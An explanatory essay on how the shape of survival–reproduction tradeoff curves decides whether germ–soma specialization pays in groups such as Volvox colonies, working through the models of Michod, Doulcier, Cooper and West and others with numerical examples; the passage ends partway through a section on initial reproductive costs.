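# Convex and concave tradeoffs between survival and reproduction, and when reproductive specialization pays

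## Survival, reproduction and the shape of a tradeoff

A life-history tradeoff is a limit on how well an organism can do two things at once, such as staying alive and producing offspring. Unlike solitary organisms, those that live in groups can get around this limit through a reproductive division of labor, in which some members attend to survival while others reproduce. In the green alga *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 cells swim and never divide, and a few large cells produce all the offspring. In a honeybee colony, the workers forage and the queen lays the eggs. Many groups do not divide labor this way. In *Eudorina*, a smaller relative of *Volvox*, every cell swims for a while and then gives rise to a new colony.

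One explanation for the difference is geometric. Whether specialization pays depends on which way the curve bends in a graph of how much a member can add to survival at each level of reproduction. The algebra also applies to members that aren't alive, so the same question arises for AI agents that divide a large task among themselves.

### Viability and fecundity

A member's viability, v, is its contribution to its own or its group's survival, and its fecundity, b, is its contribution to its own or its group's production of offspring. Biologists often multiply the two to get fitness, a measure of expected evolutionary success. When generations do not overlap, this product is the factor by which the population grows each generation. For example, if a fraction v = 0.2 of 1,000 newborns survive to breed, and each survivor leaves b = 6 offspring before dying, the next generation has 1,200 newborns,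 which is v × b = 1.2 times as many. Colonial green algae fit this case well because a parent colony dies as soon as its daughter colonies hatch, as Michod, Viossat and colleagues (2006) point out in *Life-history evolution and the origin of multicellularity*.

Multiplying viability by fertility gives different results from adding them. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, notes that a trait that makes an organism hardier but sterile has a fitness of zero, while a trait that slightly reduces viability but greatly increases fertility may be very fit. Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, in *Group Transformation*, picture the product as the area of a rectangle with sides v and b. If the sides are 2 and 8, adding one unit to the short side increases the area by 8, while adding one to the long side increases it by only 2, so the product favors balance between the two.

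The product v × b can also mislead. Sober gives the case of two mothers with ten offspring each, one with five sons and five daughters and the other with ten daughters. They may end up with different numbers of grandchildren, which a count of offspring would miss. Averages can mislead too. A population that each year either triples or dies out, with equal chances, grows by 50% a year on average but is almost certain to disappear. v × b is a reasonable measure when generations don't overlap, conditions are steady and no effects skip a generation.

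### Why one cell cannot do both

Survival and reproduction trade off partly because a cell can't use the same energy for both offspring and upkeep. Sometimes there is also a mechanical obstacle, and a well-studied example occurs in green algae.

*Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single-celled alga that swims with two whip-like flagella. It is denser than water (Solari, Kessler and Michod, 2006, *A Hydrodynamics Approach to the Evolution of Multicellularity*), so it sinks away from the light when the flagella stop. At the root of each flagellum is a basal body, which also helps organize the machinery that separates the chromosomes when the cell divides. According to Nedelcu and Michod's *Evolvability, Modularity, and Individuality During the Transition to Multicellularity*, the basal body can do this in most green flagellates while still attached to the flagellum, but in *Chlamydomonas* and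 its relatives a rigid cell wall holds the flagella in place, so the basal body has to detach. The flagellum can keep beating without it, but only for up to five cell divisions. Biologists call this the flagellation constraint, and credit Koufopanou's 1994 work for the idea that it helps explain sterile cells.

Five divisions are enough for *Chlamydomonas*, which splits into 4 to 16 cells, but not for large colonies. A reproductive cell in these algae grows to many times its starting size and then divides rapidly, with each round doubling the number of cells in the daughter colony. Five rounds make 32 cells, but *Volvox* species need 8 to 16 rounds. If every cell in the colony went through them at once, no cells would be left to keep the colony afloat.

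A single cell handles the conflict by swimming first and then dividing. *Volvox* does both at the same time in different cells. Nedelcu and Michod report that the share of cells that stay motile through most or all of the life cycle rises with colony size, from none in *Chlamydomonas* to as much as half in the mid-sized *Pleodorina* and over 99% in *Volvox*.

The constraint is probably only part of the explanation. In Solari and colleagues' calculations, a large enough colony of identical cells would sink even if its flagella never stopped beating, because the reproductive cells become too heavy as they grow. The constraint also doesn't apply to every flagellate. Doulcier and colleagues mention *Barbulanympha*, in which the corresponding structure can serve locomotion and reproduction at the same time. A tradeoff depends on the organism's body plan, and mutations can sometimes remove it.

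### Straight, convex and concave curves

The tradeoff curve v(b) gives the most viability a member can supply at each level of fecundity. Its shape is defined by its chords, the straight lines joining any two points on the curve. The tradeoff is linear if the curve runs along every chord, convex if it runs below every chord, bowing towards the origin, and concave if it runs above every chord, bowing away from the origin. The three examples below have the same endpoints.

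| Fecundity b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability v, linear | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Viability v, convex | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Viability v, concave | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The members at the two ends are specialists, which put all or nearly all their effort into one job. Those in between are generalists, which contribute to both. Two opposite specialists average 2 units of fecundity and 6 of viability. A generalist with the same 2 units of fecundity supplies 6 units of viability on the linear curve, 3 on the convex one and 9 on the concave one. The curve v(b) is strictly convex if v(b₁) + v(b₂) > 2v(b*) for every pair of different fecundities b₁ and b₂, where b* is halfway between them, and strictly concave if the inequality is reversed.

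A curve is concave or convex only if the test holds for every chord. A curve with viabilities 12, 11, 6, 1 and 0 is concave over its first half and convex over its second, so as a whole it is neither.

One reason the tradeoff curve bends is the way effort turns into results. If a member puts a fraction e of its effort into survival and the rest, 1 − e, into reproduction, its yields might be v = e^a and b = (1 − e)^a. Doubling the effort on either job then multiplies its yield by 2^a. The yield more than doubles when a is above 1, which biologists call accelerating returns, and less than doubles when a is below 1, which means returns diminish.

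- With a = 2, a member that splits its effort evenly gets v = b = 0.25. On a straight line between the two specialists, a fecundity of 0.25 would go with a viability of 0.75, so the curve lies far below the chord.
- With a = 1, the even split gives 0.5 of each, exactly on the line.
- With a = 0.5, it gives about 0.71 of each. A straight line would allow a viability of only 0.29 at that fecundity, so the curve lies above the chord.

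The slope of the curve, −(e/(1 − e))^(a − 1), confirms this for all the other points. As fecundity rises, e falls, and so does the ratio e/(1 − e). If a is above 1, the slope therefore starts steep and flattens out, so the curve is convex. If a is below 1, the slope starts flat and steepens, so the curve is concave.

Accelerating returns on both survival and reproduction are thus sufficient for a convex tradeoff, but accelerating returns on only one may not be. For example, if viability (v) rises as the square of the effort put into it and fecundity (b) as the square root, the curve is v = (1 − b²)², which bows outwards at low fecundity and inwards at high fecundity.

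### What "convex" refers to

Writers in this literature use "convex" to describe different things. Michod and colleagues and Doulcier and colleagues apply it to the curve v(b), so convexity is associated with specialists. Other writers apply it to the returns on effort, which is mostly equivalent because convex returns on both jobs produce a convex v(b). An older tradition applies it to the set of all possible phenotypes (combinations of traits), meaning the curve and everything underneath it. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the region under an outward-bowing (concave) curve is convex, while the region under an inward-bowing (convex) curve is not. "Convexity favors generalists" in an old paper can therefore mean the same as "concavity favors generalists" in a newer one.

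The older usage comes from the ecologist Richard Levins, who introduced the fitness set in 1962. He used it to study habitats, and combined survival and reproduction into a single measure of fitness. Levins (1966) restates the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He plots each phenotype by its fitness in environment 1 and its fitness in environment 2, and a mixed population falls on the straight line between the types it contains. If the two environments are similar enough for one body to tolerate both, the set is convex, and mixtures reach only points that a single type can also reach. If the environments differ more, the set is concave, and mixtures reach points that no single type can.

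Even when the fitness set is concave, the best population depends on how individuals encounter the environments. Take one specialist with fitnesses 10 and 1 in the two environments, another with 1 and 10, and a generalist with 4 in each. A half-and-half population of specialists averages 5.5 in each, so the set is concave. Suppose environment 1 makes up 60% of the world. If every individual meets both environments in small patches, Levins's measure of growth is a weighted sum. The first specialist scores 6.4, the mixture 5.5 and the generalist 4, so the best population consists entirely of the first specialist. If the environments instead alternate over time, growth multiplies from one generation to the next. The mixture still scores 5.5, which beats the first specialist and the generalist, at about 4 each.

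Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, use less confusing terms, calling a tradeoff weak where the fitness set is convex and strong where it is concave. They also qualify Levins's argument. If the types in a mixture differ genetically, selection within the population can change their proportions, so the best mixture for the population may not last. The argument works much better when a single genotype produces both types. Their example is a frog that breeds in ponds that may dry up. In their model, whenever the best single age for tadpoles to metamorphose is between 34 and 48 days, a lineage does better by producing some tadpoles that metamorphose at 34 days and some at 48.

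Charnov, Maynard Smith and Bull (1976), in *Why be an hermaphrodite?*, applied this kind of argument to sex, asking when an individual that is both male and female does better than one that is only male or only female. The standard condition for hermaphroditism, restated in *Accessory male investment can undermine the evolutionary stability of simultaneous hermaphroditism*, is that returns diminish in at least one of the two roles. If a bigger floral display makes a plant only slightly more attractive to pollinators, for instance, the extra resources do more good in seeds.

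Later versions of the theory have drawn criticism. Charnov modeled male success as x^n, where x is the share of resources going to male function, and female success as 1 − x, which gives a stable male share of n/(1 + n). Burd (2024), in *Why the Shaw–Mohler equation works and when it doesn't*, objects that every offspring has one father and one mother, so total male and total female success must be equal. With n = 1/2, however, the stable share is one third, and the formulas give a male success of 0.58 and a female success of 0.67. Burd concludes that such curves can describe the results of a mating system but do not cause them. Separate sexes can also be explained without curvature, because they prevent self-fertilization; *Dioecy in a wind‐pollinated herb explained by disruptive selection on sex allocation* treats the two explanations as compatible. Burd's objection seems worth keeping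 in mind for v(b) too, since that curve summarizes what cell walls, flagella and embryos allow, and researchers still have to show that these structures have the effects the curve describes.

### Germ, soma and how contributions combine

In a multicellular organism, germ cells can give rise to a new organism, and all other cells are soma. The swimming cells of *Volvox* are soma, and they appear to be programmed to age and die once the young colonies have left. The counterpart in insects is the sterile worker caste, whose members help raise offspring but have none themselves.

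In a clonal group, genes that make some cells sterile can still reach the next generation, even though a sterile cell has a v × b of zero. The group's cells all descend from one cell and share its genes, apart from new mutations, so the sterile cells' sisters pass those genes on. Because there is almost no genetic variation within the group, selection acts mainly between groups, and colonies with a better mix of cells leave more colonies. Michod and colleagues assume this in their model. The assumption suits *Volvox* and its relatives, whose colonies each develop from a single cell, better than it suits slime molds, whose groups do not.

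Doulcier and colleagues even say that it makes no sense to call a queen bee more successful than a worker, or a liver cell fitter than a brain cell. This is right for the cells but applies less strictly to bees, because workers are the queen's daughters, not her copies, which leaves room for conflict over who reproduces.

Doulcier and colleagues also state that the shape of a tradeoff predicts nothing by itself. It determines only which members are possible, and one still has to specify how their contributions combine. For example, two generalist cells on the convex curve in the table each have a fecundity of 2 and a viability of 3, while two specialists have a viability of 12 and a fecundity of 4 respectively. If the cells pool their contributions, the group's score is its total viability multiplied by its total fecundity, so the generalists score 6 × 4 = 24 and the specialists 12 × 4 =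 48. If each cell must survive and reproduce on its own, each generalist scores 6 and each specialist scores 0. The same convex curve therefore favors specialists when cells pool their contributions and generalists when they don't. On the concave curve, generalists do better even with pooling, scoring 18 × 4 = 72 against the specialists' 48.

Adding up contributions is a simplification. In filaments of the cyanobacterium *Anabaena*, some cells turn into heterocysts, which cannot divide but supply their neighbors with usable nitrogen. Heterocysts are usually 10 to 15 cells apart. Two side by side would supply fewer neighbors than two at the usual spacing, but a simple sum gives the same total in both cases.

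## The basic model: why curvature decides

Adding up contributions is a simplification, but it allows a short proof of which groups do best. Michod and colleagues consider a group of N cells. Cell i has a fecundity bᵢ, and the tradeoff curve gives its viability, vᵢ = v(bᵢ). The group's fecundity B is the sum of the bᵢ, its viability V is the sum of the vᵢ, and its fitness is W = VB. Each cell's fecundity determines its viability, so the problem is to find the N fecundities that maximize W.

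### The assumptions

The model has six main assumptions:

- Generations do not overlap, so fitness is viability times fecundity.
- Selection acts between groups and not within them.
- All cells face the same tradeoff curve, which runs from v = vmax at b = 0 down to v = 0 at b = bmax.
- The cells' fecundities add up.
- The cells' viabilities add up.
- Selection has already found the best arrangement.

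Michod and colleagues weaken two of these assumptions. They let W be any function that is zero when V or B is zero and otherwise increases with both. One example is W = B√V, where equal increases in viability add less and less to W. In an appendix, they also let V depend on the whole list of cell fecundities instead of being a sum of the cells' viabilities. The curvature condition must then hold for this larger function, not just for a single cell's curve. The result for concave tradeoffs also requires that V stay the same if two cells exchange fecundities. Otherwise, cells in different positions might do best in different roles.

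They keep the assumption that fecundities add up, which they find more plausible than assuming that viabilities do. The forces from beating flagella add up reasonably well in a small colony, but probably not in a large, integrated one.

Doulcier and colleagues point out that the last item on the list is an assumption of the model, not a result. Evolution may not reach the best arrangement identified by the proof, because cells that share a developmental program may be unable to change independently, and there may be no series of viable mutations that leads to it. They also doubt that more fecund cells always make a more fecund group, since very fast division might interfere with the production of offspring groups.

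### Moving two cells apart

The proof compares a group with a slightly altered version of itself. Pick two cells with fecundities b₁ and b₂, where b₁ is no larger than b₂. Lower b₁ by a small amount δ and raise b₂ by the same amount. B does not change, but V changes by

v(b₁ − δ) + v(b₂ + δ) − v(b₁) − v(b₂).

A convex curve is steep at low fecundity and shallow at high fecundity. The cell that cuts back on reproduction therefore gains more viability than the other cell loses by reproducing more, so V rises. By the mean value theorem, the change in V is δ(s₂ − s₁), where s₂ is the slope of the curve at some point between b₂ and b₂ + δ, and s₁ is the slope at some point between b₁ − δ and b₁. The slope of a strictly convex curve increases with b, so the change is positive. It is negative for a strictly concave curve and zero for a straight line.

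Because the swap leaves B alone, W rises whenever V does. This is why the exact formula for W matters so little.

### The best group on each curve

On a strictly concave curve, the best group consists of identical generalists. If two cells had different fecundities, both could move to their average, which would raise V without changing B. A group of N identical cells has W = N² × b × v(b), so each cell should have the fecundity that maximizes b × v(b), as it would if it lived alone. Michod and colleagues expect this match with the solitary optimum to be fragile, because it depends on additive viabilities and on a curve that stays the same as the group grows.

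When the tradeoff is a straight line, v = vmax − ab, the group's viability is V = N × vmax − aB. It depends only on total fecundity B, not on how B is divided among the members. W is highest when B is half its maximum, which gives W = N² × vmax × bmax/4. A group can reach this value with identical generalists, equal numbers of opposite specialists, or any other mixture with the same total fecundity.

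On a strictly convex curve, if two cells have intermediate fecundities, the group does better when one cell's fecundity rises and the other's falls by the same amount. This remains true until one of them reaches an end of the curve, so the best group has at most one unspecialized cell. If N is even, half the cells should be germ and half soma. A straight line between the curve's endpoints lies above the curve, so no group on the curve can beat the best group on the line. A group that is half germ and half soma has V = N × vmax/2 and B = N × bmax/2, which matches the best score on the line.

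In a group with an odd number of cells, the leftover cell's best role depends on how strongly the curve bends. Take three cells with vmax = bmax = 1, where one is soma and one is germ. If the third cell also specializes, in either role, W is 2 × 1 = 2. If it instead divides its effort equally, W depends on the curve. On the strongly convex curve √v + √b = 1, it supplies 0.25 of each, so W is only 1.25² ≈ 1.56. On the barely convex curve v^0.9 + b^0.9 = 1, it supplies about 0.46 of each and W is about 2.14, so the group does better if the third cell is a generalist.

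There is no general answer for curves that are convex in one part and concave in another. Michod and colleagues show that, if the curve is smooth, at most one cell in the best group can lie in the interior of a convex stretch. The mixed curve from earlier has viabilities of 12, 11, 6, 1 and 0 at fecundities 0 to 4. If two cells can take only those five positions, two opposite specialists score 12 × 4 = 48, and so do two identical cells with a fecundity of 2. The best pair scores 11 × 5 = 55 by dividing labor between a full reproducer and a helper that still reproduces a little, with a fecundity of 1.

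The shape of the tradeoff matters in a similar way for the timing of reproduction within a single life. Michod and colleagues note that convex tradeoffs favor organisms that reproduce only once, at the end of life. The age classes of these organisms specialize much as the cells of a colony do.

Generation time can also change the shape of the tradeoff curve. In Leslie's *The role of life-history tradeoffs in the evolution of cell specialization* (2013), cells grow exponentially and die at a constant rate, so doubling the generation time squares both the factor by which a cell grows and its chance of surviving. For example, if the tradeoff over one day is the concave curve v² + b² = 1, with fecundity measured as a fraction of its maximum, it becomes the straight line v + b = 1 over two days and the convex curve √v + √b = 1 over four. Leslie finds that if the curve is convex for any permitted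 generation time, the best colony has complete germ and soma specialization and the longest permitted generation. The result assumes this family of curves and that a cell can at least double in size in the shortest generation.

### Two cells worked through

With two cells and vmax = bmax = 1, the three kinds of curve give these scores. The last two columns give the group's score if the cells don't pool, which is the sum of each cell's own v × b.

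| Curve | b and v of each generalist | W, generalists | W, specialists | Unpooled, generalists | Unpooled, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √v + √b = 1 (convex) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| v = 1 − b (linear) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v = 1 − b² (concave) | 0.58, 0.67 | 1.54 | 1 | 0.77 | 0 |

With pooling, the specialists score 1 on all three curves because the curves have the same endpoints, so only the generalists' score changes. On the convex curve, a cell that does both jobs does each so poorly that two such cells reach a quarter of the specialists' score.

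On the convex curve, the swap starts with both cells at b = 0.25, where V = 0.5, B = 0.5 and W = 0.25. Moving them to 0.16 and 0.34 raises V to about 0.53. Moving them further, to 0 and 0.5, raises V to about 1.09 and W to 0.54. One cell is now soma and has no fecundity left to give up. The other can still trade its small remaining viability for more fecundity, and when it reaches b = 1, V falls to 1 but B doubles to 1, so W = 1. On the concave curve, moving the best generalists apart by 0.1 each lowers V from 1.333 to 1.313.

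The effect of specializing on W depends on whether one cell changes or two change together. Suppose that N cells on the straight line all have b = v = 0.5, so that W = N²/4. If one becomes soma and the others stay as they are, V rises by 0.5, B falls by 0.5, and W drops to (N² − 1)/4 because V and B are no longer equal. If another cell becomes germ at the same time, V and B stay equal and W remains N²/4. On the strongly convex curve, the gain from specializing outweighs the imbalance, so a lone switch to soma raises W for the two-cell group from 0.25 to 0.31.

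The model is better at predicting whether cells specialize than how many take each role. It predicts half germ and half soma, but almost all *Volvox* cells are somatic. Making somatic cells more productive does not change the prediction, because if a share p of the cells is soma, W is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at one half whatever the values of vmax and bmax. In Michod and colleagues' formula for a group that also has an initial cost of reproduction, the somatic share still never exceeds one half. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the model gives every cell the same budget, while a reproductive cell in *Volvox* grows far larger than a somatic one. The predicted share also depends on the formula for W. With W = B√V, the best somatic share would be one third.

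### Covariance and pooling

A short identity shows how a group of cells that would each fail alone can do well together. The covariance of v and b is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

cov(v, b) = mean(vb) − mean(v) × mean(b).

Since mean(v) = V/N and mean(b) = B/N, the last term is VB/N², or W/N². Rearranging gives

W/N² = mean(vb) − cov(v, b).

The first term on the right is the average score the cells would get if each had to rely on itself. The covariance is negative when cells that are good at one job are bad at the other, so subtracting it raises the group's score. For the two specialists in the example, mean(vb) is 0 and the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so W/N² = 0.25, which agrees with W = 1. The two generalists on the convex curve are identical, so their covariance is 0, and their mean(vb) is 0.0625, which agrees with W = 0.25.

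In *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Michod (2006) presents this as one of the first new properties a group acquires. He suggests that it applies to any group output that is a product of two averages, perhaps including the energy use of whole organisms and the flow of energy through ecosystems.

The covariance effect compares a group's score with the average of its own cells' scores, not with another group's score, so it doesn't by itself show that specializing pays. Two opposite specialists have a covariance of −0.25 on all three curves, yet they beat generalists on the convex curve, tie with them on the straight line and lose to them on the concave curve. The specialists always gain 0.25 from covariance, and curvature determines whether that is more or less than the generalists' mean(vb), which is exactly 0.25 on the straight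 line.

A high group score also doesn't require negative covariance. Doulcier and colleagues imagine "all-or-nothing" cells, which are either good at both jobs or bad at both. One cell with v = b = 1 and one with v = b = 0 also give V = 1, B = 1 and W = 1, but mean(vb) is 0.5 and the covariance is +0.25. Doulcier and colleagues acknowledge that no tradeoff would permit the good cell, but the comparison shows that specialists matter to a group mainly through what they do for each other.

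All of this depends on pooling, because the covariance term disappears without it. Michod justifies pooling by the order of events in a colony. The flagella move the whole colony before any cell divides, so the cells' contributions to swimming combine before the colony's survival affects how many offspring its reproductive cells leave.

Michod also tested the result in a simulation with 10,000 cells in groups of six. The tradeoff was v = e^(−4b), which is convex, and the cells began with reproductive efforts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each generation, new groups formed from cells drawn at random from the parent groups, with fitter groups contributing more. After 100 generations the cells had become full specialists. A cell living alone on this curve does best at b = 0.25, with a fitness of 0.092, which Michod puts at about half of what the groups achieved. (He uses averages for V and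 B, so these scores compare with W/N².)

A balanced group of specialists would score about 0.25 in this simulation. But random drawing leaves many groups with too many cells of one type, and by the same formula the expected score is about 0.21. The problem is worst in pairs, half of which would contain only one type. Random drawing may also explain why Michod saw no specialization on linear curves, where the algebra predicts a tie. On the line v = 1 − b, six identical generalists always score 0.25, while six randomly drawn specialists average 0.21, so generalists win unless something keeps the specialist groups balanced.

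### Partial sharing and less essential help

Members need not pool everything. Guy Cooper and Stuart West examined this in a 2018 model, in which helpers raise the viability of the group at a cost to their own fecundity. Cooper, Frost and colleagues, in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, summarize its result on curvature, which agrees with that of Michod and colleagues. Linear or diminishing returns favor members that all help equally, and accelerating returns favor a split into helpers and reproducers. (Groups in which members share only with their neighbors can be exceptions.)

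According to Oxford University's *The evolution of division of labour*, Cooper and West also found that division of labor is more likely when members share the benefits of helping more equally. A helper that keeps most of the benefit has a reason to continue reproducing, because its helping mainly improves its own survival.

The covariance identity makes this more precise. Suppose each member keeps a fraction 1 − s of the viability it produces and spreads the remaining s evenly over the whole group. The group's fitness is then the sum, over all members, of each one's fecundity times the viability it ends up with, and the average per member is

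mean(vb) − s × cov(v, b).

This score equals the fully pooled score W/N² when s = 1 and the unpooled score when s = 0. An even mix of full specialists scores s/4. A strongly convex tradeoff can make up for incomplete pooling. For example, the best identical generalists score 0.0625 on the curve √v + √b = 1, so specialists win once members share more than a quarter of their viability. On a straight line, specialists match the generalists only when members share all their viability, and on a concave curve they always score lower.

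Sharing also affects how completely helpers should give up reproduction. Take the convex curve v = (1 − b)² and a group that is half sterile helpers and half full reproducers. If a helper begins to reproduce a little, its viability falls by twice as much as its reproduction rises, because the curve has a slope of −2 at b = 0. This still raises the group's score if s is below two thirds, but above that the helpers should stay sterile. Full specialists already beat identical generalists on this curve when s is above about 0.59, so between 0.59 and two thirds a group does better with division of labor but without complete sterility.

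In the basic model, a group without viability has no fitness, but many groups could manage with little or no help. According to Oxford University's account, Cooper and West found that essential cooperation can favor division of labor even when members are less closely related and have more to gain from exploiting each other. Liu, West and Cooper (2021) later modeled this with simple formulas in *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms*. A reproducer's fecundity is proportional to 1 − ε + εP, where P is the share of helpers in the group and ε, the essentiality of cooperation, runs from 0 (help makes no difference) to 1 (no reproduction without help).

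If the group descends from l unrelated founding cells, and each founder's descendants coordinate their roles, the stable share of helpers is 1 − l/(ε(l + 1)), or zero if that is negative.

| Founding cells | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The bottom right entries support the claim about essential help. Even with four competing lineages, a fifth of the cells become helpers if reproduction is impossible without them. The top right entry is the half-and-half split of Michod and colleagues. When ε is 0.5 or less, there are no helpers even in a clonal group, because the fecundity they would add is worth less than the offspring they would give up.

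These percentages measure how many helpers there are, not how specialized each one is. Liu and colleagues assume that helpers are fully sterile to keep the mathematics manageable, but note that this varies among real microbes. The stalk cells of the slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* are sterile, while cells of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that secrete protein-digesting enzymes for the group can still reproduce.

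### Is fitness transferred?

In the two-cell example on the convex curve, specialization raises W/N² from 0.0625 to 0.25, while the average of each cell's own v × b falls from 0.0625 to 0. Michod takes this as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group. In his view, germ cells and somatic cells are both altruists, since each type gives up something it would need to live alone. The group then can't be divided without destroying its parts, and this makes it an individual. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* explains a related idea, "fitness decoupling", in which a group's fitness is at first proportional to that of its members but later stops being so. The paper describes the concept as influential in theory and as a guide for experiments, but criticizes it as a metaphor.

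Doulcier and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the idea that cells transfer fitness to the group. They argue that fitness is supposed to predict evolutionary success and isn't a substance that can be transferred. If somatic cells had zero fitness, the theory would predict that they disappear, yet they appear in every generation. The cells are also clones, so on this view they all have the same fitness, which is the expected success of their shared genotype. And since a group consists of its cells, Doulcier and colleagues find it hard to see how either could prosper at the other's expense.

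They trace the apparent conflict to a comparison across two environments. The cell's score, v × b, ignores the births and deaths of groups, while the group's score counts them. The two scores must agree when calculated in the same environment. In their account, the cell shifts its energy from traits that would help it live alone to traits that are useful in a group.

In papers from 2014 and 2020, which Doulcier and colleagues discuss, Deborah Shelton and Michod proposed avoiding these objections by defining "cell fitness" as the fitness a cell would have without the group, which they call counterfactual fitness. On their account, a transition to a new kind of individual has at least begun if cells' fitness in the group differs from their counterfactual fitness, but has not taken place if the two are the same. In the example, a generalist on the convex curve has a counterfactual fitness of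 0.0625, and a specialist has a counterfactual fitness of zero. Doulcier and colleagues think this is a reasonable test of whether a transition has happened, but add that it does not explain how one happens, and that nothing has literally moved from cell to group.

The straight-line case supports their caution. A pair of specialists and a pair of generalists both have W = 1, but each generalist could live alone with a fitness of 0.25, while a specialist could not live alone. Cells can therefore lose their independence without any gain to the group, which would be odd if the group's fitness came from what the cells lost.

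Some researchers still use the older language. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes work by Dinah Davison and Michod, who conclude that a transfer of fitness has occurred in human culture, although they recognize that culture may have no reproductive division of labor. They assign the higher-level fitness to integrated groups of traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game, rather than to groups of people. Traditions may well face tradeoffs too, but applying the 2006 proof to them would require measuring how much each tradition adds to its group's survival and spread.

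## What makes the curve convex: fixed costs and group size

The basic model gives the best group for each curve, but not the reason a curve would be convex. Accelerating returns on both jobs would be enough. Michod and colleagues propose a more specific cause, the initial cost of reproduction, which is the effort a member must make before it can produce any offspring. Examples include a plant growing a flower and an animal performing a mating display. In volvocine algae, the group that includes *Chlamydomonas*, *Eudorina* and *Volvox*, a cell must grow large enough to become a whole colony.

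### Effort spent before the first offspring

Take a cell with vmax = bmax = 1, and let e₀ be the share of its effort that it must spend on reproduction before any offspring appear. A sterile cell spends nothing on reproduction and has a viability of 1. A cell that reproduces even slightly has already paid e₀, so its viability is below 1 − e₀. If the rest of the tradeoff is a straight line, the curve is

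v = (1 − e₀)(1 − b) for b above 0, and v = 1 at b = 0.

With e₀ = 0.2, viability drops from 1 to 0.8 as soon as the cell starts to reproduce, then falls linearly to 0 at b = 1. A chord from the sterile cell to any reproducing cell lies above the curve, and a chord between two reproducing cells runs along it. The drop therefore makes the straight tradeoff convex, though not strictly convex. Two generalists with b = 0.5 have a viability of 0.4 each, so together they score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A sterile cell and a full reproducer score 1 × 1 = 1. In general, an even mix of specialists scores 1/(1 − e₀) times as much as the best generalists.

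Michod and colleagues use the term "bonus" for the viability that a sterile cell saves. Only a group can benefit from this saving, because other cells have to do the reproducing.

### Why larger colonies pay more

A volvocine embryo already contains every cell the adult colony will have. After its release, the colony grows only because its cells enlarge and produce more extracellular matrix, the material that holds them together. A reproductive cell must therefore grow large enough to supply all the cells of a daughter colony, about 8-fold for an 8-cell *Gonium* colony and about 32-fold for a 32-cell *Eudorina* colony. Solari and colleagues found that the radius of a fully grown reproductive cell rises roughly as N^0.31 across species, where N is the number of cells in the colony, so its volume is nearly proportional to N.

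The cost may set in more gradually than the formula implies. Solari, Ganguly and colleagues note in *Multicellularity and the functional interdependence of motility and molecular transport* that larger germ cells in *Volvox carteri* produce daughter colonies with more cells. A germ cell that stops growing early might therefore make a small colony instead of none. Michod and colleagues present the sudden drop as a simple approximation to a smoothly convex curve, which would also favor specialists.

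### One cell changing alone, or two together

Even with an initial cost, a group may lose by making a single cell sterile, because V and B fall out of balance, as in the basic model. Michod and colleagues calculate how large the cost must be to outweigh the loss. Take a group in which every cell has half the maximum fecundity, with total fecundity B, and add one more cell. If the new cell is sterile, it raises W by vmax × B. If it is a generalist like the others, it raises W by (1 − e₀) × vmax × (B + bmax/4). The sterile cell is the better addition when e₀ is greater than

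e_crit = bmax/(4B + bmax).

With bmax = 1, the seven existing members of a future 8-cell group have B = 3.5, so the critical cost is 1/15, or about 0.067. In a 32-cell group, B is 15.5 and the critical cost is 1/63, or about 0.016. This threshold falls because the bonus multiplies the fecundity of all the other cells, while the loss from imbalance stays the same. e₀ also rises with colony size, so large colonies are more likely to pass the threshold for both reasons. Size may help in another way, since *The fitness costs of reproductive specialization scale inversely with organismal size* reports that larger organisms give up less growth by making sterile cells.

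If two cells can change together, the threshold disappears. An 8-cell group with an initial cost of 0.05, which is below the critical value, gives these scores:

| Members | V | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 generalists | 3.80 | 4.0 | 15.20 |
| 7 generalists, 1 sterile cell | 4.33 | 3.5 | 15.14 |
| 7 generalists, 1 full reproducer | 3.33 | 4.5 | 14.96 |
| 6 generalists, 1 sterile cell, 1 full reproducer | 3.85 | 4.0 | 15.40 |
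| 4 sterile cells, 4 full reproducers | 4.00 | 4.0 | 16.00 |

Either change alone lowers W, but both together raise it. Together they are the swap from the basic model, which leaves fecundity unchanged and raises viability by exactly the bonus. So any positive initial cost favors specialists on an otherwise straight curve. When one cell becomes sterile, the others can also compensate together by each raising its fecundity a little.

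Which condition applies in nature depends on what a mutation can change. A mutation has to overcome the critical cost if it only makes one cell sterile, but not if it alters the roles of several cells. Mutations that alter several cells are plausible in *V. carteri*, where asymmetric divisions early in development determine which cells become germ and which become soma.

### When most of the curve is concave

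An initial cost can make sterile cells worthwhile even if the tradeoff is concave among all the cells that reproduce. Suppose v = 1 − b² for every b above 0, while a sterile cell has a viability vmax greater than 1. The best identical generalists are the same as in the earlier two-cell example, with b about 0.58 and a viability v* of 2/3. Michod and colleagues derive two thresholds:

- **Sterile cells pay when vmax exceeds 2v\*, which is 4/3 here.** Making 1% of the cells sterile lowers the group's fecundity by 1%. Because W is a product, the group gains only if viability rises by more than 1%, which requires each of those cells to more than double its own viability.
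- **The other cells should become pure germ when vmax reaches 2.** Near b = 1, raising each reproducer's fecundity by 1% lowers its viability by about 0.02. At this point the group has one sterile cell for each reproducer, so the loss is less than 1% of the group's viability only if the sterile cell supplies more than 2. For other curves, the threshold is bmax times the steepness of the curve at bmax.

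When vmax is between 4/3 and 2, the best group has both sterile cells and reproducers that still contribute to survival. The reproducers have a fecundity of √(vmax − 1), and the sterile share of the group is (3vmax − 4)/(4(vmax − 1)). The last three columns of the table give W/N² for large groups.

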